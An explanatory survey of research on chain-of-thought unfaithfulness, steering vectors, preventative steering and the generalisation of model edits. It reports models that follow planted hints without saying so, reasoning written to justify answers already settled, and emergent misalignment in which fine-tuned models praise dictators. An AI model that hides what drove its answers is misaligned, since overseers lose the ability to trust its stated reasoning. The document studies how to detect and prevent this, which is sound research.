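Developers and safety researchers read chains of thought to learn why a model gave an answer, but the text often omits something that influenced it. In *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B a mathematics problem whose right answer was B, and the model answered E. When they added a hint pointing to B, the model wrote a plausible derivation of B that never mentioned the hint, so someone who read only that response could not tell that the hint had played a part.

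### Why a chain of thought leaves things out

An Alignment Forum post, *unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning*, suggests two reasons why a model might not mention a hint it used. Training may teach models to omit some information. Most sentences in a chain of thought may also be there because they help the model reach an answer, and admitting the use of a hint doesn't help. In *Believe it or Not*, Singhal and Kumar trained a small model, Gemma 3 1B, until it answered 98% of questions correctly with hints and 38% without, and it never mentioned the hints. This shows that training can make a model use hints without disclosing them, but they were trying to create this behaviour, so it doesn't show that ordinary training does the same.

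A model may also determine its answer before it writes out its reasoning. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, trained linear probes on the residual stream just before the reasoning begins, and concluded that chat models have often determined their answer by then. The reasoning may then justify an answer the model already had.

### Testing with planted cues

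Researchers can't usually know everything that influenced an answer, so they plant one influence themselves. Suppose a question asks which planet spins fastest, with the options Mars (A), Jupiter (B), Saturn (C) and Neptune (D). The right answer is B, but the prompt adds, "A Stanford professor really thinks that the answer is C." The model might respond in four ways:

| Chain of thought | Answer | Cue use | Cue acknowledgment | Hidden cue use |
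|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saturn has the shortest day. | C | Yes | No | Yes |
| The professor is probably right about Saturn. | C | Yes | Yes | No |
| The professor says Saturn, but Jupiter is faster. | B | No | Yes | No |
| Jupiter has the shortest day. | B | No | No | No |

Cue use means choosing the option the cue points to. Cue acknowledgment means mentioning the cue in the chain of thought, whatever the answer. Hidden cue use is cue use without acknowledgment, and researchers report it as a share of the responses that used the cue. If 50 responses choose C and 20 of them never mention the professor, the rate of hidden cue use is 40%.

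Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested 12 open-weight reasoning models with six kinds of cue. When a cue changed the answer, the models acknowledged it between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time, depending on the model. In a companion study, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), Young notes that changing the classifier used to count acknowledgments can shift the measured rate by up to 30 percentage points.

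The companion study also compared the chain of thought with the answer the user sees. In 55.4% of the cases where a model followed a misleading cue, words related to the cue appeared in the chain of thought but not in the visible answer. In another 11.8%, they appeared in neither. Steering for acknowledgment is meant to reduce omissions from the chain of thought.

### Two studies with different yardsticks

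*Probing and Steering Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness in Language Models* (Occhipinti, Abate and Schoots, 2026) reports directions in the middle-to-late layers of reasoning models that partly encode whether a chain of thought is faithful, meaning it reflects what led to the answer. Steering along these directions recovered up to 46% of monitorability, with collateral effects below 5%. Steering vectors built from text the model hadn't written worked about as well as those built from its own responses.

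Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, then asked how widely such steering works. They tested Gemma-3 4B, Qwen-3.5 9B and Gemma-3 12B with four cues, each pointing to a wrong answer:

- the professor's opinion
- a block of metadata that lists the answer
- code from a grading program that reveals the answer
- a message saying that the model has gained unauthorised access to the answer

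They used all four cues on GPQA's science questions, but only the professor cue on MMLU and on BBH, a set of harder BIG-Bench tasks.

They built each steering vector in four ways. The contrastive vector is the usual difference in means between responses that acknowledge the cue and those that don't. The synthetic vector uses responses filled in from templates, so nobody has to run the model and judge its responses. For the last two, they adjusted a vector by gradient descent until the model assigned high probability to a chosen text, which was either an acknowledgment of the specific cue or a general resolution to consider the hints in the problem, without naming any cue.

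Nguyen and colleagues compared each steered response with the unsteered response to the same prompt. A response "converts" if it acknowledges the cue only with steering, and "regresses" if it does so only without steering. Their main measure is

Δack = (converted − regressed) / all responses

Suppose 40 of 100 unsteered responses mention the cue. Steering makes 20 of the other 60 mention it, but 8 of the original 40 no longer do. Then Δack is (20 − 8)/100, or +0.12. Occhipinti and colleagues count recovery only among responses that were unfaithful before steering, and report losses separately. Their recovery rate here would be 20/60, or 33%.

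The difference is just as large with real results. With the professor cue on GPQA, 45% of Gemma-3 12B's unsteered responses didn't mention the professor. Steering converted 22% of all responses, or about half of the silent ones, which is similar to Occhipinti and colleagues' best figure of 46%. But 16% of all responses regressed, so Δack was only +0.06. The two studies' figures therefore can't be ranked against each other. Occhipinti and colleagues report low collateral effects, which suggests that their steering caused fewer losses, but they studied reasoning models, while the two Gemma models are ordinary chat models.

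### Where steering worked

Only Gemma-3 12B acknowledged cues reliably more often with steering. The table shows its results for the professor cue with the contrastive vector.

| Test | Converted | Regressed | Δack | Hidden cue use | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 29% | 3% | +0.26 | 31% → 5% | −7 points |
| BBH | 13% | 3% | +0.10 | 33% → 23% | +1 point |
| GPQA | 22% | 16% | +0.06 | 39% → 37% | None |

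The GPQA result for this cue alone could be noise, since its 90% confidence interval runs from −0.03 to +0.15. The average over all four cues was +0.07, and more than half of that came from the unauthorised-access cue (+0.18). The grading code gave +0.01. Gemma-3 4B hardly changed on any test. On GPQA, Qwen-3.5 9B improved slightly with two cues and got slightly worse with the other two. Three models, the largest with 12 billion parameters, are too few and too small to show whether steering needs a large model.

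### A vector can transfer without working everywhere

Nguyen and colleagues found that steering worked in few settings, but where it did, almost any of their vectors worked. On GPQA, a vector built from one cue raised acknowledgment of a second cue about as much as a vector built for the second cue. Vectors built on different datasets were similarly interchangeable.

The effect of a borrowed vector depended almost entirely on where it was applied. It correlated strongly with the effect of the matched vector in the test setting (0.87 across cues and 0.97 across datasets), but hardly at all with the borrowed vector's effect in its original setting (0.11 and 0.22). Part of the strong correlation comes from measuring both effects on the same questions. Using separate halves of the questions lowered it to 0.41 across cues and 0.75 across datasets. The paper attributes the remaining gap from a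 perfect correlation to noise in the smaller samples. For example, steering had no effect on Qwen on MMLU or BBH, yet vectors built on those tests raised its acknowledgment of the professor on GPQA.

How the vector was built mattered just as little. On MMLU, all four methods gave Gemma-3 12B a Δack between +0.24 and +0.28. For the professor cue on GPQA, the contrastive and synthetic vectors pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.80, but the two optimised vectors were almost at right angles to them.

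Several directions may lead to the same behaviour, or much of the effect may come from disturbing the model at that layer, whatever the direction. The experiments didn't include random vectors of the same length, which would help separate these explanations. Such controls can matter a great deal. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) removed a direction linked to identifying security flaws and changed a model's verdict on 15 of 59 pieces of code. Removing random directions changed between 5 and 11 verdicts.

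Tripling the steering strength from 2.5 to 7.5 left Δack on MMLU at +0.28, which raises a similar question. The effect may already have reached its maximum at 2.5, but Nguyen and colleagues tested nothing weaker in their main experiments. However, a random disturbance should remove mentions as well as add them, and nearly all the changes on MMLU were additions.

They also steered at a different layer for each setting, which makes the datasets harder to compare. They chose the layer whose probe best predicted acknowledgment on test questions, and every probe had overfitted its training data. The transfer results reduce this concern somewhat, because they kept each vector at its original layer when they applied it to another dataset. The BBH vector, added at layer 3, still raised acknowledgment on MMLU, where the matched vector was added at layer 10.

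### Less hidden use, at some cost

Steering mostly didn't make the model follow the cue more often. This was a risk because steering could raise acknowledgment simply by drawing the model's attention to the cue, and following it more often would be harmful when the cue is wrong. On MMLU, Gemma-3 12B's cue use rose only from 32% to 35%, while the share of those uses that were hidden fell from 31% to 5%, or from about 16 to about 3 of the 160 test questions. Over the four cues on GPQA, cue use went from 71% to 70% and the hidden share from 48% to 42%.

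Choosing the cued option is only indirect evidence that a model used the cue, since it could make the same mistake without it. But the models chose the cued option in between 76% and 87% of their errors, compared with a third if they had picked randomly among the three wrong options. The measure also misses cases where the cue influences a model without changing its answer.

The table shows no general loss of accuracy, but the one clear drop, 7 points on MMLU, came where steering had its largest effect. Steering also made degenerate text, such as endless repetition, 2 to 3 percentage points more common on average. The rate of degenerate text could only rise, because Nguyen and colleagues kept only questions whose unsteered responses were sound. Any change to the model's text might therefore have caused some of the increase.

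### Is mentioning a cue the same as reporting its influence?

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue that tests like these confuse faithfulness with completeness. A chain of thought is a short summary of a very large computation, so it has to leave things out. It can describe the real reasoning without naming the cue, and it can also name a cue that did not decide the answer.

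They tested the first possibility by taking reasoning that a model had written under the influence of a hint but that never mentioned it. They then gave the model this reasoning with the original question, from which the hint was absent. If c is the model's reasoning without the hint, c_hint is its reasoning with the hint, and P is the probability of the hinted answer, the effect carried by the reasoning is

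P(question, c_hint) − P(question, c)

When the hint was a professor's opinion, this effect was clearly different from zero in all three small models and on all three datasets. The reasoning carried some of the hint's influence without mentioning it, so the reasoning wasn't just a justification added afterwards.

Zaman and Srivastava also sampled many responses to each question. With 16 attempts, Gemma 3 4B had a nearly 90% chance of mentioning the professor at least once, which they take as a sign that single responses are often incomplete. However, only 36% of the mentions their automated judge reported were real, and each extra attempt adds another chance of a false positive. The rate barely rose with more attempts for hints hidden in metadata or marked with black squares, so false positives probably don't explain the whole increase.

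Nguyen and colleagues accept that acknowledging a cue doesn't establish faithfulness. They reply that steering left the model's use of the cue roughly unchanged and reduced its unacknowledged use, so the vector is unlikely to work by making the model rely more on the cue.

A drop in hidden cue use, with cue use unchanged, doesn't show that the new mentions accurately report what influenced the answer, because a vector that made the model comment on anything unusual in the prompt would have the same effect. Such a vector would add mentions even where the cue made no difference, and the figures for Gemma-3 12B fit this pattern. On MMLU, steering produced about 43 more responses that mentioned the professor, but only about 18 more that both mentioned the professor and chose the cued answer. On GPQA, Nguyen and colleagues note that most of the gains for the professor cue were in responses that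 hadn't used it. Some of these mentions may be accurate, because a model can consider a cue and reject it. The judge checked only whether the response mentioned the cue, and nobody compared its decisions with human ones.

Li and colleagues set a higher standard, counting a reasoning step as faithful only if the model's activations encode its content and this encoding helps cause the output. In their test with authority hints, an automated monitor correctly identified which answers had changed, but so did a rule that used only the final answer, so the monitor's success did not test whether the reasoning was faithful. Seven analyses of the model's internals failed to isolate a compact mechanism behind the changed answers.

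### When the answer comes before the reasoning

A chain of thought can also mislead about when the model reached its answer. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied this in the large reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. They predicted the final answer at many points in each chain of thought, using a probe on the model's activations, a prompt that forced the model to answer immediately, and a second language model that read the text so far. They call the reasoning performative if the first two methods can predict the answer long before the text reveals it.

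In one example, R1 had to choose the meaning of the term "New World Order" from four options. The probe predicted R1's answer with over 90% confidence before the reasoning began. R1 still wrote that it needed to recall the term, then went through all four options three times while the probe's confidence stayed the same.

To measure the gap over many questions, they compared how quickly the probe and the text reader became more accurate as the reasoning went on. A difference near zero means that both improved at about the same rate. For R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU, where many questions need only recall, and 0.012 on the harder GPQA Diamond. For GPT-OSS, the two values were closer, at 0.435 on MMLU and 0.227 on GPQA Diamond.

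Some of R1's apparent deliberation was genuine. On MMLU, backtracking, reconsideration or sudden realisations appeared in 2.0% of reasoning steps in responses where the probe was highly confident throughout, compared with 4.5% in other responses. On a question about Python, R1's reasoning identified a difference between two versions of the language, and the probe's prediction switched to a new answer at about the same point as the text did.

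Steering for cue acknowledgment doesn't address this kind of omission. A response could mention the professor and still present a decision made at the start as the result of careful comparison. Gemma-3 12B gained most from steering on MMLU, the test where R1's reasoning was most performative. If Gemma also settles these answers early, steering may add a sentence about the professor to reasoning text that had little effect on the decision. No one has tested this, and the two studies share no models.

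## Can component edits guide or replace fine-tuning?

Most of the edits so far act on a model after training, and even ThinkEdit's permanent change to the weights involves no further training. Fine-tuning is still the usual way to teach a model a new skill, but it changes many weights and sometimes teaches unwanted things. Interpretability might help by showing developers which few heads or layers to train. A trained steering vector might replace a full set of new weights. Developers could also steer a model during training so that it learns a task without picking up a bad trait from the data.

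### Training only chosen heads

LoFiT (2024) selects a few attention heads and trains a vector to add to each one's output. Pinpoint tuning (2024) retrains the weights of a few heads to make a model less sycophantic. The best heads to train aren't necessarily the best ones to steer, because training does little to improve a head that already works well.

Work on machine translation makes this distinction. To translate "it" into German, a model has to find the noun that "it" refers to, and a head might help by attending from the pronoun to the noun. *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* separates three facts about such a head. The head may attend to the noun on average. The model may need this attention, in which case accuracy drops when researchers set it to 0.01. More attention may also help, in which case accuracy rises when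 they set it to 0.99. Only the last test finds heads with room to improve, and Mąka and co-workers used it in 2025 to choose heads for fine-tuning. Testing all the thousands of combinations of heads and word pairs takes a lot of computation, so the newer *Scaling Attention Head Analysis* ranks them by gradient first and tests only the most promising, which reduces the computation by more than 96%.

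### Does training change the parts that interpretability finds?

Choosing parts in advance makes sense only if training would have changed those parts anyway. In *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this by comparing a model's circuits before, during and after fine-tuning. A circuit is the small set of components, and connections between them, that accounts for most of a model's performance on a task. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the 1.4-billion-parameter model Pythia on five kinds of arithmetic it was initially bad at. They scored every connection with a variant of attribution patching and kept the top 5%. These circuits reproduced more than 77% of the model's performance before and after training.

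During fine-tuning, the components in the circuit mostly stayed the same, while the connections changed two to three times as fast in the three tasks compared. Earlier studies found that fine-tuning mainly adds components to an existing circuit, but those studies used tasks that the models could already do. Components may look more stable than connections partly because of how change was measured, since a component presumably stays in the circuit as long as any one of its connections does.

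Wang and colleagues used these changes to improve LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a common form of fine-tuning that uses fewer computing resources. LoRA freezes a weight matrix and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to it. The rank is the width of the thin matrices. For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix, LoRA with rank 8 trains 16,000 numbers instead of a million. The new method, CircuitLoRA, uses rank 32 for the five layers whose connections changed most and rank 8 for the rest.

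| Accuracy | Parameters trained | Adding and subtracting | Multiplying and dividing | Sequences | Least common multiple | Linear functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 16 | 0.88% | 78.4% | 95.5% | 83.4% | 91.2% | 97.3% |
| Five random layers | 0.72% | 77.5% | 95.5% | 81.7% | 90.4% | 97.7% |
| CircuitLoRA | 0.72% | 82.7% | 96.0% | 92.2% | 92.6% | 99.4% |
| Full fine-tuning | 100% | 79.2% | 95.8% | 91.5% | 91.4% | 100% |

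The random layers are the right control because they use exactly as many parameters as CircuitLoRA. CircuitLoRA beat them on all five tasks, by 4.0 points on average, though the sequence task alone accounts for about half of that average. The gap shrank to 2.0 points when both methods used higher ranks. Each figure is an average of five runs.

CircuitLoRA chooses its layers using the circuit found after fine-tuning, so a developer has to fine-tune the model once before using the method. The comparison therefore matches the number of parameters but not the total effort. Wang and colleagues found a partial workaround for two-step problems such as (61 − 45) × 45, in which they chose the layers by merging the circuits for the separate steps. This gave 65.5% accuracy, compared with 67.2% using the circuit for the full task and 62.3% using random layers.

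### Training a vector instead of the weights

Steering vectors usually come from contrasting examples, but developers can also train them. Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, froze all of a model's weights, added a vector of zeros at each layer, and trained only the vectors by reinforcement learning. The model wrote 16 answers to each mathematics problem, and a program checked them. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the average reward for that problem:

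advantage = reward − average reward

If a correct answer earns 1 and 4 of the 16 are correct, each correct answer has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one has −0.25. Training adjusts the vectors to make answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely.

The table gives average scores on six mathematics tests. The models chose each token at random according to its probability, except in the second row.

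| | Qwen2.5-Math 7B | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 14.3 | 11.7 |
| Before training, always taking the likeliest token | 24.8 | 21.5 |
| One trained vector per layer | 42.9 | 25.8 |
| Full fine-tuning | 43.8 | 26.4 |

With the first row as the baseline, the vectors recovered about 96% of the gain from full fine-tuning in both models. In Qwen, the vectors contain about 100,000 numbers, while the model has more than 7 billion weights.

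The second row makes the result for Llama less impressive. Always taking the most likely token raised the untrained model's score by 9.8 points, two-thirds of the gain from full fine-tuning. Much of Llama's training may therefore have taught it to choose words less randomly. Over this stronger baseline, the vectors added 4.3 points for Llama and 18.1 for Qwen.

Ordinary fine-tuning can also learn a steering vector. Engels, Nanda and Rajamanoharan (2025), in *Interim Research Report: Mechanisms of Awareness*, used LoRA on a single feed-forward block to train Gemma 3 12B to prefer risky or safe options. The adapter learned to add one vector, and training a vector without an adapter also worked. The two vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.5, so the two training methods produced related but different solutions.

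### What the trained vectors do

To see what the vectors had learned, Sinii and colleagues trained them one at a time. Training only the vector in Qwen's last layer raised the score to 29.4, about half the gain from full fine-tuning. No later layer processes this vector, so it can only make some tokens more likely and others less. It mostly made the model begin its answer with "To".

Sinii and colleagues then removed the vector and added "To" to the end of each prompt. This raised the original model's score by 10 to 11 points, about three-quarters of the last-layer vector's gain. In Llama, the favoured first word was "Step". When the model always took the likeliest token, adding "Step" to the prompt worked better than the vector, perhaps because the vector also disturbed every later token.

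A vector in the second-to-last layer did better, with 36.9 in Qwen. The last layer's attention block and feed-forward block both process it, so Sinii and colleagues fed the vector into one part at a time. The feed-forward block accounted for most of the extra gain. The rest came through the values of a single attention head, and the head's choice of tokens to attend to made almost no difference. If the vector adds the same amount u to every token's value, and the attention weights are a₁, a₂ and so on, the head's result is

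a₁(v₁ + u) + a₂(v₂ + u) + … = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + u

because the weights sum to one. The head adds u whatever it attends to. A vector trained at the point just after the attention block did at least as well, scoring 38.8. Besides "To", the second-to-last vector favoured words about the process of solving a problem, such as "calculations" where the model would have written "solution", as well as line breaks and the symbols that begin comments in Python code. In Llama, no single head explained the remaining gain.

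Sinii and colleagues also moved complete sets of vectors between related models. They scored each transfer so that 0 means no improvement and 1 means the same improvement as the model's own vectors. Vectors trained on a base model scored 0.55 to 0.94 on its instruction-tuned version, while transfer in the opposite direction scored only 0.28 to 0.38. Vectors from Qwen2.5-Math 7B helped the ordinary base model (0.74) but made the instruction-tuned one worse (−0.34), so transfer needs testing even between closely related models.

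### Steering towards a fault to prevent it

Fine-tuning can teach a model more than its training data seem to contain. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code and found that some began to praise dictators and recommend crimes when asked unrelated questions, an effect they called emergent misalignment. The effect largely disappeared when they presented the same code as material for a security course.

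Subtracting the vector for an unwanted trait, such as evil, after fine-tuning can help, but then the developer has to steer every response. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Chen, Arditi and co-workers proposed preventative steering, which instead adds the vector throughout fine-tuning and stops when training ends.

A toy calculation shows why this can work. Let a be the amount of the trait in the model's own activation, starting at 0. Suppose that the model predicts the training data best when the total amount is 3, and that the developer adds a fixed amount ε. The loss, which measures the prediction error that training reduces, is

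loss = ½(3 − a − ε)²

Training pushes a up or down by an amount proportional to 3 − a − ε, until nothing is left to correct.

| Added amount ε | Loss before training | First push on a | a after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.5 | +3 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.5 | +1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 2 | −2 | −2 |
| 7 | 8 | −4 | −4 |

Without steering, training has to produce the whole trait by changing the weights. With ε = 3, the vector produces the trait, so training doesn't need to change the weights. With ε = 5, the vector produces too much of the trait, so training pushes the model's own activation in the opposite direction. The last column shows what remains when the developer removes the vector.

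### How well the explanation fits

In *Shifting the Gradient*, Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) looked for these effects in Qwen 2.5 7B. They trained it on answers that recommended things such as making people doubt their own reality to open their minds. A judge model then scored how evil its answers to new questions were, from 0 to 100. The score was 91.7 after ordinary training and 33.3 after training with preventative steering at their usual strength of 2. With a milder version of the data, steering cut the score from 34.3 to 1.3.

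The first push also changed direction, as the toy model predicts. Before training, the data pushed the activation towards evil, with a cosine similarity of 0.012 between the push and the evil vector. Adding the vector changed the similarity to −0.021. A random vector of the same length barely protected the model, which still learned 98% of the evil it would have learned without it. The data weren't pushing the activation along the random direction, so adding that vector had no useful push to reverse.

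Preventative steering can also reduce a trait that a model already has, which is why the last column has negative values. Grant and colleagues continued training an evil model on more evil data, and its score for the trait ended 61 points lower with steering than without.

The loss fell when the vector was present at strengths up to 1, but at a strength of 2 it was higher than without steering, and the protection kept improving as the strength rose. A popular explanation, that the vector "explains away" the bad content and leaves less for the weights to learn, does not fully account for this, because it implies that the loss should fall when the vector is present. The toy model also allows for a higher loss. At ε = 7, the loss starts higher than without steering, but the trait still falls.

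The toy model does not explain some other results. After training with the vector at a strength of 2, the language model's own activations were further from evil than the original model's, but its answers still scored 33 for evil. It had presumably learned part of the trait in a way that did not depend on this direction.

An experiment on the gradients suggests the same. During one pass through the evil data, Grant and colleagues changed only the part of each gradient that lay along the evil vector, without editing the activations. Forcing that part to point away from evil protected the model, lowering the score from 90.0 to 0.5. Deleting it left the score at 89.6, so removing the push towards evil was not enough to protect the model.

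### What preventative steering costs

The best case for preventative steering over later correction comes from an experiment with harmless data. Chen and Arditi (2025), in *Follow-up Experiments on Preventative Steering*, trained Qwen 2.5 7B on 1,000 facts about events after its original training data ended, each rephrased as 20 questions and answers. A new true fact resembles an invention in that the model wouldn't otherwise have written either. This similarity may explain why learning the facts made the model more likely to make things up.

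| | Accuracy on the new facts |
|---|---|
| Before training | 6% |
| After ordinary training | 93% |
| Ordinary training, then steering against hallucination | 37% |
| Preventative steering | 79% |

Chen and Arditi set both kinds of steering to the strength that returned hallucination to its original level, so the last two rows compare equally successful corrections. Preventative steering also preserved the model's MMLU score, including when the training data were clean.

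Steering during training can also stop a model from learning harmless behaviors. Grant and colleagues rewrote the evil answers in capital letters and checked whether the model still learned to write in capitals. After ordinary training, 99.4% of its letters were capitals, compared with 50.8% after training with steering at a strength of 2. Higher strengths removed nearly all of the evil behavior but also stopped the model from learning to write in capitals, although the vector had nothing to do with capitalization.

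The method doesn't work equally well for every trait. When Grant and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 7B on data full of invented claims, steering reduced its hallucination score only from 99.3 to 86.0. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) found that hallucination stayed at 70% or more in three models, even at the highest steering strength they tried. These two studies steered a single layer, while Chen and Arditi steered all layers. That may explain part of the difference in results, but the training data also differed.

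Tang and colleagues also found that steering against hallucination had an unintended effect. On HarmBench, a test of harmful requests, it cut the success rate of attacks on Qwen 2.5 7B from 72.3% to 4.4%, far more than it cut hallucination. Much of this drop may come from reversing the effect of training on the hallucination data, which had made the model much more willing to comply. Steering against sycophancy gave mixed results, and attacks on Llama succeeded slightly more often (11.9%, up from 8.2%). Each figure comes from a single run, so small differences like this one may be due to chance.

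### Removing a direction while the model learns

The opposite approach is to delete an unwanted direction from the activations throughout fine-tuning. Unlike deleting it afterwards, this makes the model learn the task without that direction.

Suppose a model can fit its training data through a general bad character, p, or a narrow habit, n, and needs p + n = 3. If both start at 0 and training raises them equally, they end at 1.5 each. Deleting p after training removes the bad character but leaves only half of what the task requires. If the developer instead deletes p throughout training, changing p doesn't affect the loss, so training doesn't raise it. Training raises n to 3, and p is still 0 when the developer stops deleting it.

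Casademunt and colleagues introduced a method of this kind, concept ablation fine-tuning, in 2025. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that it reduced emergent misalignment about tenfold in Qwen2.5-Coder 32B and Mistral Small 24B. The same paper notes that researchers must train, for each model, a tool that splits activations into simpler features, then interpret those features by hand. The method may therefore not be practical across many models and sizes.

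Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, found the directions to remove without using any bad training data. He had Qwen 2.5 14B read the same text twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt describing the same speaker as careful. Because the text was identical, the differences in activations reflected how the prompt had described the speaker. Nadaf reduced these differences to a few directions for each of four subjects, including code and sports, and found that the four sets overlapped heavily.

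After ordinary fine-tuning on bad data, 27.7% of the model's answers were broadly misaligned. When Nadaf removed the shared directions throughout training, none were. Removing the same number of random directions made no difference. Adding the persona directions to a model that had not been trained on the bad data caused misalignment in up to 45.4% of its answers.

These are strong results from one model, but the toy example doesn't fully describe them. Going by that example, the model should still have learned the narrow habit the data were meant to teach, but removing the directions removed that too. This is no loss when the data teach bad advice, but a developer who wants to keep a useful skill would need to know that it doesn't depend on the same directions.

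Nadaf also tried removing the directions from the weight gradients while leaving the activations alone. Misalignment barely changed, at 26.6% compared with 26.7% without the removal. Similarly, Grant and colleagues found that deleting the evil part of the training signal had no effect. The likely reason is that a gradient describes only the immediate effect of small changes. As long as the model can still use the direction when it runs, changes to other weights can strengthen it indirectly.

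Editing the weights after training also failed. Nadaf tried three such edits, and the tendency toward misalignment survived all of them. After the most precise edit, about 97% of the activity that carried the trait reappeared in the directions he had cleared.

### Defences that need no vector

Developers can get a similar effect with inoculation prompting, in which they tell the model to be evil during training and drop the instruction afterwards. Grant and colleagues compared this with preventative steering. Where they could, they chose strengths at which the two methods interfered about equally with learning to write in capitals. On Qwen 2.5 7B, the two gave similar protection against evil. On Llama 3.1 8B, the prompts reduced the evil score to 0.9, while preventative steering left it at 55.8. Steering had its clearest advantage on models that were already evil, where the prompts did little.

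*In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) compared preventative steering with several alternatives on four sets of bad data (code, law, medicine and security). In ordinary fine-tuning, preventative steering worked very well against broad misalignment, and the model's answers stayed coherent. But it also made the narrow task harder to learn, much as in Nadaf's experiment.

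With reinforcement learning, the vector could stop the model from learning the task at all, because the model writes its own answers and, if steered towards evil, may rarely write one that earns a reward. Ordinary fine-tuning is less exposed to this problem because the developer supplies the answers. Steering seems better suited to reinforcement learning when it promotes behaviour the developer wants. *VSPO* (2026) uses a steering vector to vary a model's answers during reinforcement learning, so that training can build the behaviour into the weights, where it lasts without further steering.

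The best method overall in Kaczér and colleagues' comparison mixed ordinary, well-behaved examples into the training data. They chose examples that an aligned model predicts well and misaligned models predict badly:

score = (misaligned loss − aligned loss) / aligned loss

An example with losses of 3 and 2 scores 0.5, and one with losses of 2.1 and 2 scores 0.05. Training on the first example does much more to keep the model aligned. Many of the highest-scoring examples were refusals, which made the model answer ordinary questions less coherently, so Kaczér and colleagues filtered those out. The remaining examples prevented most of the broad misalignment and still let the model learn its task. Choosing them required several deliberately misaligned models, but no knowledge of which heads or directions produced the misalignment.

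## Does an edit made for one task work on another?

Developers build a steering vector or choose a set of heads from a few examples, then use the edit on text that differs from those examples. An edit can survive one kind of change and fail under another. It may have to work on:

- new inputs of the same kind, such as more questions about flattery
- new prompt wording, such as a different system prompt (the standing instructions a developer places before a conversation)
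- a new dataset, where the same behaviour comes up in different material
- a new task, where the model has to do something else
- a new model, or another checkpoint (a saved version) of the same model

A claim that steering works on a new model can mean that researchers reused the same vector or that they built a new one with the same method. They can reuse a vector only between closely related models, because its numbers refer to positions in one model's activations. For unrelated models, they have to build a new vector.

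### New inputs of the same kind

Tan and colleagues were the first to measure how much steering varies from one input to the next. They tested contrastive activation addition in Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat on 40 datasets, mostly of multiple-choice questions that a language model had written. The behaviours ranged from an interest in music to narcissism and power-seeking. For each behaviour, they built a vector from 40% of the questions and tested it on another 50%.

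Their measure starts from the model's logits, its raw scores for each token:

propensity = logit(answer showing the behaviour) − logit(other answer)

They measured propensity at seven steering strengths between −1.5 and 1.5 and fitted a straight line. The slope of that line is the steerability. In the toy model of flattery, the slope is 2.5 for every prompt, but real models are less regular. Here are two hypothetical questions about the same behaviour:

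| | Strength −1 | Strength 0 | Strength 1 | Steerability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Question 2 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Average | −0.25 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.75 |

The vector appears to work on average, although it pushes question 2 the wrong way. Tan and colleagues found inputs with negative slopes for every behaviour, and on several datasets these were almost half of all inputs. Some behaviours hardly responded to steering. A new search on the worst datasets nearly always picked the same layer, so a badly chosen layer doesn't explain these results.

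Some of the variation came from the answer labels. Tan and colleagues had randomised which letter stood for the behaviour, so the vector shouldn't have favoured A or B, but some vectors still worked much better when the target answer was B, and others when it was A. When the answers were "Yes" and "No", the models were generally easier to steer towards "Yes". Balancing the data can keep a letter out of the vector, but it can't make the model respond equally to the vector for both letters. Correcting the model's general preference for one letter doesn't help either, because that changes the starting propensity and not the slope. These label effects explained a large part of the variation on some datasets and very little on others.

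### New prompt wording

Tan and colleagues changed the wording by adding an instruction that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. For example, they used "You believe you are being watched by humans" to discourage the belief that nobody is watching the model. In some tests, they built the vector under a neutral prompt and applied it when the user gave such an instruction. In others, they built it under a system prompt that encouraged the behaviour and applied it when the user discouraged it, or the reverse.

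Behaviours that were easy to steer under the original prompt were usually easy to steer under the new one. The rank correlation between steerability under the two prompts was 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen. On average, though, the vectors worked less well under the changed prompts, particularly in Qwen. The rank correlation doesn't measure this drop because it compares only the order of the behaviours, so it would still be 1 if every behaviour lost half its steerability.

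To compare individual cases, they divided the slope of the borrowed vector by the slope of a vector built under the new prompt. This ratio, the relative steerability, is 80% if the borrowed vector has a slope of 0.8 and the other has a slope of 1. It tended to be higher when the unsteered model behaved similarly under both prompts, though the relationship was weak (correlations of −0.26 and −0.46 with the difference in behaviour). This is a problem for developers, who usually steer a model to make it do something it doesn't already do.

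All these tests scored a choice between two short answers, so they don't show how the vectors would affect longer text. A more recent paper, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), still lists changed prompts among the conditions where steering works poorly, and looks for the cause in the geometry of the activations.

### New subjects, and heads that change sides

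Edits sometimes work quite well on new datasets. The heads and vectors that CREST found on mathematics also shortened a 32B model's reasoning about code, science and scheduling. For cue acknowledgment, Nguyen and colleagues found that the dataset they steered on mattered far more than the one they built the vector from. Neither result shows whether a head has the same function in each subject.

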